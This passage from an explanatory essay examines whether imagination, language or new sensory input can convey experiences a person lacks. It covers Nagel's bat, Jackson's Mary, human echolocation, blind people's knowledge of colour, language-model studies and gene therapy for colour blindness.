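½ × (3, 0) + ½ × (5, 0) = (4, 0)

which is another grey. She can blend as many greys as she likes, in any proportions, and the second number will stay at 0. Exaggerating a difference between two greys doesn't help either, because any multiple of 0 is 0. She can fill every gap in the series of greys without getting any closer to red.

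This argument is a geometrical version of Nagel's claim that a person cannot imagine what sonar is like by adding to, subtracting from and modifying their own experiences. It assumes that imagination can only blend and stretch what experience has supplied, and that the experience to be imagined has a dimension that the person's own experiences lack. Both assumptions seem safe for the woman and red, but a critic can challenge either one for people and sonar.

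### Mary and what she lacks

A famous 1982 thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson also concerns a woman who has seen only greys. Mary lives in a black-and-white room and studies colour vision through black-and-white books and television. She learns every physical fact about light, eyes and brains. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

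Jackson said that Mary's powers of imagination were beside the point. If the physical facts were all the facts, she would know what red looks like already and would have no need to imagine it. His argument is therefore about knowledge, where Nagel's was about forming a conception. (Jackson later changed his mind and accepted physicalism.)

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that when Mary sees the tomato, she gains abilities but learns no new fact. She can now recognise red things by sight, remember how red looks and imagine it at will. Similarly, a person might know everything about the physics of bicycles and still fall off one. Lewis held that the best way, and perhaps the only way, to learn what an experience is like is to have it (quoted in Kind 2018, *What Imagination Teaches*). He qualified the claim because he thought that sufficiently precise brain surgery could in principle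 give someone the same abilities without the experience. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, Mary's confinement limits what she can imagine and recognise but not which facts she can know.

The philosopher Earl Conee answered with an example that resembles Hume's. Martha can visualise any shade that lies between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red. Someone has told her which two reds it lies between, but she has not yet tried to picture it. She already has the ability to imagine cherry red, but she does not seem to know what it looks like until she uses that ability. Conversely, a man staring at a paint sample knows how that exact shade looks, though a minute later he might not be able to recall it or pick it out from similar shades. These cases make it hard to hold that knowing what an experience is like is just a set of abilities, but they don't show that Mary learns a non-physical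 fact. On many physicalists' view, her room had limited her concepts, and she learns to think of a fact she already knew using a new concept, much as someone who knew all about water might learn to think of it as H₂O.

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She isn't fooled, because she knows in complete detail how blue and yellow objects would affect her nervous system and can tell from her reactions that the banana is blue. Dennett thinks people share Jackson's intuition only because they picture a woman who knows a great deal rather than *everything* physical.

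Dennett's warning is fair, since nobody has much idea what such complete knowledge would be like. But the banana story shows only that Mary could name the colour once she had seen it, and Jackson asked what she knew beforehand. Dennett later described a robot Mary who calculates which internal state a red object would put her in, then puts herself into that state. She would learn what red looks like without seeing a red object. But producing the state in herself is close to having the experience, and humans cannot use textbook knowledge to rewire their own brains.

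### Imagination as a skill

The philosopher Amy Kind argues in *The Philosophers' Magazine* that Nagel and Jackson underrate imagination. Imagining is a skill, and some people are much better at it than others. An acrobat's contortions seem impossible to people who can't do them, and people with ordinary imaginations may also be wrong about what a skilled imaginer could achieve. Kind (2022) discusses how people might train this skill in *Learning to Imagine*.

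In a technique Kind calls scaffolding, a person uses familiar experiences to build up to an unfamiliar one. Someone without children might start from love for a partner, a sister and a dog, and work towards imagining what it is like to love a child. Kind's most impressive example is Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designs equipment for handling cattle and trained herself to see her designs from a cow's point of view. Kind claims that scaffolding can sometimes let people imagine experiences radically different from any they have had.

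One objection is that nobody could tell whether such an attempt had succeeded. Kind replies that people do not normally raise this doubt about a designer who imagines a sofa in a living room, and that later events often show whether the imagining was accurate. The designer sees the sofa in the room, the new parent compares the real feeling with the imagined one, and Grandin's cattle react as she predicted.

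A defender of Nagel can accept all these successes, because none of them clearly requires a new dimension. Parental love may be stronger than other kinds of love, but it is still love. Cows see, hear, smell and get frightened, as people do. The cattle's behaviour is also better evidence about *what* frightens a cow than about how the fear feels to it. New parents can compare the feeling they imagined with the one they now have, but people who imagine being a bat cannot make this check, because they never become one.

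Kind is right, though, that failing to imagine an experience is weak evidence that nobody could. Nagel needs a reason to think that people could not imagine it from their own experiences, however skilfully they used them. In Mary's case, there is such a reason, because combining greys only produces other greys and never red. For the bat, Nagel's reason was the biological claim that sonar resembles no human sense.

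### What neuroscience might add

Kathleen Akins (1993), in *A bat without qualities?*, argues that the study of bat brains could undermine Nagel's confidence, because nobody can say in advance what science will reveal about another creature's point of view. People feel sure that science must leave something out because they divide an experience into what it represents and how it feels, and assume that science can reveal only the first. Akins denies that anyone can separate the two. She asks readers to picture a messy office and then remove everything the picture represents, including the shapes and colours, while keeping its "feel", which nobody knows how to begin doing. If the two are inseparable, detailed knowledge of what a bat's sonar represents might also reveal something of what sonar is like.

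In another paper, "What is it like to be boring and myopic?", Akins looked at what the sonar does represent. Sean Allen-Hermanson sets out her argument in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*. A hunting bat follows a set routine of searching, approaching and closing in. Its auditory neurons respond to narrow features of the echo, such as the target's range or direction, and at each stage it seems to drop information it no longer needs. Akins compared this to a panel of dials. If a few simple rules can turn the readings into wing movements, we need not suppose that the bat also pictures a world of objects. It might then have no point of view at all, and Nagel would be wrong to assume that there is something to imagine.

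Allen-Hermanson replies that bats are more flexible than this. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat doesn't start the search again, as a fixed routine would require. It keeps closing in or goes back one stage, as if it remembered what it was chasing. Bats can tell broad-leaved trees from conifers by their echoes. When experimenters put an obstacle in a flight corridor, bats changed their flight and calls and then gradually stopped reacting, presumably because they had learned where it was. Narrow tuning proves little, since many human sensory neurons also respond to simple features such as edges. Akins acknowledged much of the bats' flexibility and did not take a final position on whether they are conscious.

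Her argument about the messy office is harder to dismiss, but it isn't enough to establish her conclusion. Even if no experience has a feel without representing something, it doesn't follow that anyone who knows what an experience represents can work out how it feels. Mary can know that a certain visual experience represents a round, shiny tomato of a certain colour a metre away, but most people would say she still doesn't know how the tomato looks. Akins conceded that her study of bats gave disappointingly little insight into their subjective state. Nagel would regard what it did reveal as progress towards an objective phenomenology.

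### People who echolocate

The most direct challenge to Nagel comes from people who use sonar. Some blind people click their tongues and listen for the echoes, well enough to ride bicycles. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight experienced echolocators and found that they could detect a 3-centimetre change in the position of a disc half a metre away. That change alters the echo's arrival time by less than a fifth of a millisecond.

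García-Lázaro and Teng (2026), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation*, played simulated clicks and echoes through earphones to four blind experts and 21 sighted novices. The participants had to say whether a virtual object was to the left or the right. Three of the experts were right 88 to 99.5% of the time. The fourth, who had lost his sight at 14, was right 56.5% of the time, and the novices were at chance. As a group, the experts could locate objects that were closer to the midline when they heard more clicks, which suggests that they build up a perception of the object over several echoes.

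Ordinary people can learn to echolocate. *Human Echolocation*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Michael Gordon, describes a 1944 experiment in which blind and blindfolded sighted people walked towards a large board and tried to stop just short of it. After about thirty trials, the sighted people did roughly as well as the blind ones. When the experimenters played noise into their ears, everyone walked into the board every time. In *Human click-based echolocation* (2021), Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues trained 14 sighted and 12 blind people for ten weeks. Both groups improved considerably, and some people matched experts on some tasks.

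Human echolocators, unlike bats, can describe their experience, as the neuroscientist Mel Goodale points out in VICE's *Human Echolocation Isn't Just for the Blind*. Daniel Kish, who lost his second eye at 13 months and now teaches echolocation, says in Smithsonian magazine's *How Does Human Echolocation Work?* that each click lights up the scene like a flash, giving "a kind of three-dimensional fuzzy geometry". For him, density and texture work something like colour, and a hedge seems soft and wispy. According to Discover's *The Blind Individuals Who See By Sound*, he cannot say whether this is like seeing, because he has no memory of sight. Some people who went blind later in life call it visual and describe flashes and shadows.

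Many blind people, by contrast, used to believe that they felt nearby objects as pressure on the face, and one man in the 1944 experiment gave up this belief only after a long series of trials and several collisions. Schwitzgebel and Gordon also cite an interviewer who spoke with eight blind people and concluded that sensing silent objects is its own kind of experience, neither heard nor felt on the skin. Schwitzgebel once identified nine out of ten shapes by their effect on sound but was still unsure whether a square sounded square to him. People can evidently use echoes without being able to say what the experience is like.

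Nagel anticipated some of this in a footnote, where he mentioned that blind people detect objects by clicks and cane taps, and suggested that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine a bat's sonar roughly. His defenders can add that the people Norman and colleagues trained learned to echolocate by practising, not by imagining it, so any new experience they gained came from using their ears. Human sonar is also much coarser than a bat's. Echolocators report that an object has to be about the size of a drinking glass before they can locate it, while bats catch flies. Human and bat brains may also process echoes differently. In expert human echolocators, echoes activate areas that process vision in sighted people. James Simmons, a neuroscientist who studies bat sonar, thinks that bats keep the timing of echoes in an auditory form and do not turn it into a vision-like map.

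These replies support the general limit better than they support Nagel's example. He wrote that bat sonar works like no sense humans have, but this is wrong, because people can do a crude version of it with their ears. Allen-Hermanson suggests that echolocation is a form of hearing, which human experts could help others to understand. If so, a bat's experience might differ from a human expert's mainly in speed and detail, and someone skilled at imagining could extrapolate from familiar experiences to the bat's, much as Hume's man might picture a blue slightly darker than any he has seen.

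An electric fish would now suit Nagel's argument better than a bat. Some of these fish surround themselves with a weak electric field and detect objects by the distortions the objects cause in it. People have no receptors for such distortions, so there are no human experts who could describe what sensing them is like.

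## What can be learned about a missing sense through language

Blind people hear sighted people talk constantly about what they see, whereas electric fish cannot tell people what electric sensing is like. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that children born blind hear largely the same language as sighted children, including words for purely visual things. Language therefore gives blind people a second route to visual information.

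Spoken descriptions of colour lose information because they depend on the speaker's eyes, brain and vocabulary. Kim, Elli and Bedny point out in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019) that English speakers call both cherries and raspberries red, though their colours differ. Some content may never be put into words. Bedny et al. (2019) quote the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who observed in 1970 that people easily report that orange is more similar to red than to blue, but can say nothing significant about the experience of orange itself. If they were right, sighted speakers can express mostly structural content, such as similarities between colours, so even an ideal listener would learn little else from them.

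### How talk carries visual structure

A single sentence may carry little information about colour, but many sentences together reveal how colours are related, even if nobody states it. Suppose that in a small collection of English sentences, three colour words turn up near three other words this many times:

| | fire | flower | sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| orange | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 3 | 4 |

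These counts are invented. A common way to compare two rows is to multiply them column by column, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two rows multiplied together. The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 5 for every row here. This gives:

- red and orange: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / 25 = 0.96
- red and blue: (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.48
- orange and blue: (4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4) / 25 = 0.36

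Scores range from 0, for rows with nothing in common, to 1, for identical rows. The counts alone therefore put orange closer to red than to blue. The counts have this pattern because the people who write about fires can see them.

A listener can also work out things that no speaker mentions. Someone who knows that manufacturers colour sweets by flavour and that a packet usually contains several flavours can guess that the packet contains several colours.

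Word patterns and reasoning together could convey a lot of structural information about colour: which colours are alike, which objects share a colour, and why. It is harder to see how they could convey what red looks like. If a printer replaced "red", "orange" and "blue" with nonsense words throughout the collection, all three scores would stay the same.

### The colour circle in people born blind

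Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, tested whether people born blind know how colours are related. She compared 16 college students who were totally blind from birth, 16 who had lost their sight completely at about 15, and 16 with normal vision. According to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, each participant received 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words such as green and gold, and ranked the pairs by similarity. Marmor then used multidimensional scaling to map the names, placing those judged similar close together. The names formed a circle for all three groups, including the students born blind, running roughly from red through orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue and purple to violet.

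The students judged only two names at a time, so they could have produced the circle without ever thinking of colours as a circle. They may also have learned the order of the rainbow at school, which gives most of the circle but not the join between violet and red. Later rankings of nine hue names fitted less well. Every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, although some overlapped with colour-blind people.

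Language seems to pass on even rather arbitrary associations. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, and Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind from an early age do too, though less strongly (*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, 2018).

Blind people also know a good deal about seeing itself. Kim and colleagues describe research in which blind and sighted adults both treated staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief, and distinguished a flash from a glow in similar ways. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who already knew that colours belong to physical objects and can be perceived only with the eyes.

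### Which animals are white

Someone can know how colours are related without knowing which things have them. Kim and colleagues asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into groups by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The sighted participants also described their groups in words. The table shows how much these descriptions agreed, measured roughly as the chance that two words picked at random would be the same. It also shows how closely the blind and sighted groups' sortings matched, with 1 being a perfect match.

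| Feature | Agreement in sighted people's words | Match between blind and sighted sortings |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind participants did worst on colour, which sighted people could usually describe in a word or two. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. When sorting animals by colour, sighted people put pigs with flamingos, and polar bears with sheep and swans, but the blind participants' sortings showed no such groups. Some blind participants' judgements of shape and texture were indistinguishable from sighted people's, but none of their colour sortings were.

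Kim and colleagues argue that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. Blind participants' mistakes fit this account. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants picked the parrot, while 63% of blind participants picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference is occasionally more accurate than sight. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

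This kind of inference works badly for colour because polar bears, sheep and swans have little in common apart from being white. Kim and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, which goes back to Locke. Blind people can connect the word "round" with things they have felt, but they can connect "white" only with other words, which may make it harder to remember which animals are white. If so, experience would make facts about colour easier to remember but would not be necessary for learning them.

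Blind people can learn what colour things are if they hear it often enough. Most know that school buses are yellow, which nobody could infer from what a bus is for. Their ignorance of animal colours therefore comes from not hearing them mentioned enough, rather than from an inability to learn them.

Blind people may make less use of what they know about colour, however. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants gave less weight to colour than sighted ones when judging how similar two objects were, even when they knew the objects' colours.

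### Why things have the colours they do

In 2021, Judy Kim and other colleagues compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people on a broader set of questions about colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the three experiments, in which participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects, judged whether two objects of the same type would probably share a colour, and explained why objects have the colours they do.

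Blind and sighted participants differed most over what colour particular objects are. Nearly all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half the blind participants did. The groups agreed much more about which objects vary in colour. Both thought that two books might well differ, but that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match, since strawberries grow that way and a stop sign's colour has a purpose.

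Participants might have been repeating things they had heard about strawberries and stop signs, so the researchers also asked about invented objects. They described a remote island where people used green "Enly" gems for power and yellow "Kanpas" to spray chemicals in the home, and asked how likely the next example of each object was to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people again made similar judgements. Both groups expected colour to be more consistent among natural objects and manufactured objects whose colour served a purpose than among other manufactured objects.

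Blind and sighted participants also gave similar explanations. About half of each group attributed the colours of objects such as stop signs to convention, and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see. One blind participant thought polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat, according to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022). Their fur is white, but the reasoning makes sense for an animal that lives in the cold.

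The study's blind participants often did not know arbitrary facts about colour but understood the principles well, at least if deeper understanding means knowing why things have colours. This is nearly the opposite of a common intuition that Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, described to the National Eye Institute (2021). On that view, which goes back to Locke, a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. Locke was more concerned with knowing how colours look, which the experiments did not test.

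In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues looked more closely at how people make such inferences. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Having many colours would help one object in each pair do its job but would be irrelevant or distracting on the other.

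Sighted participants' estimates correlated with those of a separate sighted group at 0.72 on average, and blind participants' estimates did so at 0.59. Other sighted people rated how much having many colours would help each object do its job. Those ratings predicted the estimates of sighted (0.84) and blind (0.82) participants about equally well.

Blind and sighted people seem to have reached their answers in partly different ways. One sighted person said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind person said that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference within each pair, the two sighted groups agreed more closely (0.86) than blind and sighted people did (0.51), perhaps because sighted people could remember objects they had seen.

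### What language models learn from text

People born blind still have touch, hearing and smell, so studying them cannot show what language alone supplies. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, offer a closer test because some have had no other input. Abdou and colleagues (2021) and Patel and Pavlick (2022) found early evidence that such models pick up some of the structure of colour, such as red being closer to orange than to green.

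Hauptman and colleagues asked a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 their questions about objects. Its estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, and like them it assigned more colours to objects that benefit from having many. Some of its answers were odd, including a very high number for scrapbooking tape. Within pairs, its estimates resembled blind people's (0.60) more than sighted people's (0.23). That might be because GPT-4 and blind people both depended on language, but with only 30 pairs the difference could also be due to chance.

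Hauptman and colleagues cite research in which smaller language models gave green as the colour of bananas, a mistake that blind people seem to avoid. The models made it because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual, so green bananas come up often in text. GPT-4 correctly gives even the colour of axolotls as pink, but it was trained on far more text than any person takes in. Its predecessor GPT-3 learned from about as much text as someone could read in 20,000 years, according to Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

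Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 concepts with ratings from four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings covered features with no direct link to the senses, such as how exciting a thing is. Sensory ratings measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, such as smell, and motor ratings measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the torso.

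For each model and feature, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings matched a person's less closely than two people's ratings match each other. They found no sign of such a gap in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features, but the same was true of only 4 of 24 for sensory features and 2 of 20 for motor features. All six of those sensory and motor comparisons involved GPT-4.

This looks like good evidence that text conveys abstract features better than sensory ones, though the decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features is less even than those counts suggest. When Xu and colleagues compared how people and models arrange whole sets of concepts, the OpenAI models did only slightly worse on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, and much worse on motor features. The Google models did about equally badly on sensory and motor features. A low score also doesn't prove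 that text cannot convey a feature. Models may score low on motor features because people seldom write about which muscles they use.

Xu and colleagues also found that models with visual training matched people better on visual features. They count GPT-4 among these models, but Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. If that version had learned from images, its answers about fairy-tale books are weaker evidence of what text alone can teach.

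All four of these models are now old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using experiments psychologists had run on people. In one, participants read an abstract noun and list whatever comes to mind. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensory and motor content, emotions and inner states, and word associations, and checked whether people and models used each category for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did.

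The models did far better when the question named the feature. When asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, touch and emotion, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76, not far below the 0.87 estimated for people. Larger models were better at rating features but no better at listing them. The two fairly small Gemma models that the researchers examined in detail still fell far below the human level on sensory ratings, though some of their internal features tracked people's sensory ratings.

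So the models have much of the relevant information but do not draw on it unprompted as people do. Blind people who know that bananas are yellow but give colour little weight may be a milder example of the same thing. Chlapanis and colleagues found that training on images did not close the gap, so the models' lack of senses may not explain it. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, were somewhat closer to people, so part of the gap comes from that later training. The listing task used abstract words, so we can learn little about red from it.

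### Whether thinking can make up for poor perception

Many current models accept images, but they misread pictures that most people find easy to interpret. They are also very good at reasoning, so they can help show whether reasoning compensates for weak perception.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and the main score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly on four tries each. A model that was right 99% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would score only about 85%, because it would need 16 correct answers for each set (0.99^16 ≈ 0.85).

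The researchers ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort. At low effort it produced an average of 29 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per question, and at high effort 6,616. The extra reasoning made a large difference to mathematical and symbolic tasks and very little to visual ones:

| Type of task | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 55.1% | 97.5% |
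| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, and a second model gave the same classification in 84% of cases. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about things people easily see, also found consistent weaknesses.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models score lower on the exam than they would on everyday questions. But they selected the mathematical questions the same way, so this filtering does not obviously explain why reasoning helped so much more with mathematics.

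The data-processing inequality may explain part of the shortfall. A model converts a picture into numbers before reasoning about it. If pictures of three and four steamless mugs produce the same numbers, no amount of reasoning can tell them apart. But across all types of question, only about half of the shortfall in the main score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. The rest came from questions it got right at least once. Unless those successes were lucky guesses, the model had the information it needed but used it unreliably.

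The models also had to answer without tools. A person unsure of a count looks again or moves closer, so thinking helps partly because it leads people to gather new visual information. A model that could enlarge parts of the picture might gain more from reasoning than these did.

Better perception helps more directly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision and averaged 204 tokens of reasoning per question over the whole exam. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 47.9% on vision and averaged 13,775 tokens. Companies count these tokens differently, but the gap is large enough to show that long reasoning does not guarantee good vision.

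Thinking can make up for a weak or missing sense when the answer follows from something the thinker already knows. A blind person who knows what stop signs are for can work out that they need a consistent colour. The number of mugs without steam in a particular picture doesn't follow from other knowledge, and the colour of a flamingo mostly doesn't either, so a person has to look or ask someone who has.

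### What matching answers show

When blind and sighted people give the same answers about colour, they might share an experience of colour, an understanding of its structure, or only the answers. Marmor's circle doesn't rule out the last possibility, because someone could reproduce it by memorising a list of 36 pairs. The judgements about Enly gems are good evidence that blind and sighted people share a general understanding of how colour works, because the gems are invented and nobody could have memorised facts about them.

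Similar judgements about colour names are not evidence of a shared experience. Marmor's first group had never seen colours and her second had seen them for about 15 years, yet the names formed a circle for both, so the task cannot distinguish people who have seen colours from people who haven't. Colour-blind people are an even clearer example. They produce the usual circle when they rank colour *names* by similarity, but when they rank the colours themselves, the circle collapses along the red-green dimension. Their answers about the names reflect what they have learned from other people rather than what they see.

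Geometry gives another reason for doubt. If colours are arranged in a circle by similarity, rotating or reflecting the circle leaves every distance between its points unchanged, so the distances cannot determine which look belongs at which point. Real colours are less symmetrical than a perfect circle, since the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, and a full enough description might rule out such swaps. Even then, a set of sounds with exactly the same pattern of similarities would also fit the description.

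The wording of a question can also make blind and sighted people's answers similar. Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who had been blind from early childhood and 17 sighted people how strongly people experience various things through each sense, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating for vision was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group. The researchers had asked about "people" because they assumed that blind participants would answer 0 for vision if asked about themselves. The visual ratings therefore measure knowledge of what other people experience. Blind participants rated touch higher than sighted ones did (3.35 against 2.74), which probably has more to do with their own experience.

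A language model's answers can read like sighted people's reports of having seen things. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its estimate for instruction manuals, its answer began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". The version they used could not process images, so the phrase is better evidence of how sighted people write than of anything GPT-4 had seen.

When blind people's answers about colour match those of sighted people, they show one kind of shared awareness. Nobody seriously doubts that blind people are conscious, so when they say that orange is closer to red than to blue, they are consciously aware of that fact, much as Jackson's Mary is before she leaves her room. The same answer from a language model shows that it has learned the structure, but doesn't show that it is aware of anything, as with the colour camera.

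## What happens when a new sensory input is added

Language can teach blind people a lot about colour, but probably not how it looks. Scientists have also tried supplying a missing input directly, by adding a pigment to the eye, aiming a laser at single cells or turning a camera's picture into touch on the skin. If a new input leads to new awareness almost at once, the limit was in the sense organ. Otherwise, it may be partly in the brain, perhaps because the brain developed without that input. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the new signal may just have been too weak.

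### Adult monkeys with a new cone pigment

Male squirrel monkeys are red-green colour-blind, while some females have three types of cone. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) describe treating two adult monkeys that had lacked the long-wavelength (L) pigment from birth. They injected a virus carrying the human gene for it beneath each retina. They estimated that 15 to 36% of the middle-wavelength (M) cones began to make the new pigment alongside their own. These cones responded more to long wavelengths than the other M cones did, so the eye in effect had three types of cone.

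The monkeys had learned to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones in return for juice. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could find the patch only by its colour. For over a year before treatment, both monkeys failed to find blue-green or red-violet patches, even at the strongest colours available. About 20 weeks after the injections, they began to find both. Earlier work had shown that an added gene takes about that long to become fully active in this species. The improvement lasted more than two years, although the monkeys still needed colours at least two and a half times as strong as a female with natural three-cone vision did.

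Mancuso and colleagues tested the treated monkeys on hues across the whole range where they might still have had a gap in their colour vision, and the monkeys could tell them all from grey. They tested the whole range because the treatment might only have changed which colours the monkeys missed. An animal with two types of cone always confuses some hue with grey, and altering one of its pigments moves that hue along the spectrum. The monkeys could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet. This is good evidence that their brains kept the signals from altered and unaltered cones apart, even though the monkeys had not grown up with both. The limit on this kind of discrimination had been in the retina, and the brain probably needed little rewiring, since the behaviour changed roughly when the pigment became plentiful.

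Mancuso and colleagues say that nobody can determine what the monkeys now experience, but they suggest that the new ability may reuse circuits for seeing blue and yellow. Before treatment, these circuits compared S cones with M cones. Afterwards, some would compare S cones with ordinary M cones and others with altered ones. Blue-green light that used to look grey would still leave the first group balanced but push the second slightly towards blue. Red-violet light would push the second group towards yellow.

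The monkeys may have found the patches by a faint or speckled blue or yellow, both of which they had seen before. Alternatively, their brains may have treated the difference between the two groups of circuits as a new dimension, so that they saw red and green for the first time. A stricter test would have made them tell blue-green from pale blues of many different strengths, which a monkey using only the old colours should sometimes confuse. Passing that test would still show only that the monkeys registered a third dimension, not how it looked to them.

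Human patients could describe what they saw, but their colour words alone would not settle the matter. In *Plasticity in perception*, Isherwood, Joyce and colleagues (2020) note that people with only two types of cone name many colours much as everyone else does, perhaps by relying on differences in brightness. They also describe a study in which people with milder deficiencies wore glasses that exaggerated red-green differences. After a few days, the wearers reported stronger red-green contrasts even with the glasses off. If those reports are accurate, their brains had not been making full use of the cones they already had.

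### People who grew up with only rods

About one person in 30,000 has achromatopsia, an inherited condition in which the cones do not work from birth. People with the complete form rely on their rods, which all contain the same pigment, so they see no colours. They also have blurred vision and find daylight uncomfortable. Several teams have tried to repair the cones by injecting a working copy of the faulty gene.

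Farahbakhsh, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, tested four children aged 10 to 15 before gene therapy and again 6 to 14 months after it. Surgeons treated only the weaker eye of each child. The researchers used pairs of colours that excite the rods almost equally but the cones differently, so a square of one colour on a background of the other should be nearly invisible to someone using only rods. Two of the four children improved until they could locate the square at the faintest contrast in the test with the treated eye, but not with the other one.

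Brain scans of the same two children showed new signals from the cones reaching the visual cortex. Neighbouring points in this part of the brain respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, forming a map. Before treatment, only signals from the rods produced a map. Afterwards, signals from the cones produced a second map that lined up with the first. Random noise would be very unlikely to produce this match. The other two children showed no change on either test, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues could not explain why. A conference abstract, *Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy*, reports similar signals in most of seven patients treated between the ages of 8 and 16.

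The children who located the square had detected a difference through their cones, but they might have seen it as a difference in lightness rather than colour. One of them said the treated eye saw "better" and mentioned reading traffic signs, but measurements of that eye's sharpness of vision showed no significant improvement.

Some other patients have described something closer to colour. In *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, DeMarco reports that one woman sent a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers to Ayelet McKyton, a neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. "Wow, this looks glowing," the woman wrote. "Can you tell me what color it is?" Another patient said that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen. According to a passage from McKyton's paper reproduced by CFHU, the patients had no suitable words for what they saw, but when pressed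 they said that red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background".

The woman with the bedspread resembles Jackson's Mary, though without Mary's scientific education. She noticed a new look and had to ask which colour it was. But her description doesn't establish that she saw red as other people do, or that the look was new in kind. By "glow" she may have meant an unfamiliar experience for which she had no closer word, or an odd combination of brightness and depth.

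In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (2023), McKyton and her colleagues hid a coloured stripe among grey stripes of many intensities, so that patients could not find it by lightness alone. All four patients could find a red stripe with the treated eye, but none could with the untreated one. One also detected yellow, and another detected yellow and cyan. But the patients took a long time to find a red circle among grey ones, and longer when there were more grey circles. People with ordinary colour vision spot the red circle straight away however many grey ones surround it. McKyton told DeMarco that the patients see red differently from grey, but that nobody yet knows whether they can tell one colour from another.

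Larger trials have also had modest results. *First-in-Human Gene Therapy Trial of AAV8-hCARp.hCNGB3 in Adults and Children* (2023) found no consistent improvement among 23 patients over six months, although colour vision improved on some measure in six of them. The trial had no untreated group, so some of those six may have improved by chance or through practice. *Visual Tract Integrity Before and After Gene Therapy in Congenital Achromatopsia* (2025) reports that patients did not have a "eureka moment" in which they saw the full range of colours, and rules out the breakdown of the nerve fibres that carry visual signals as a reason.

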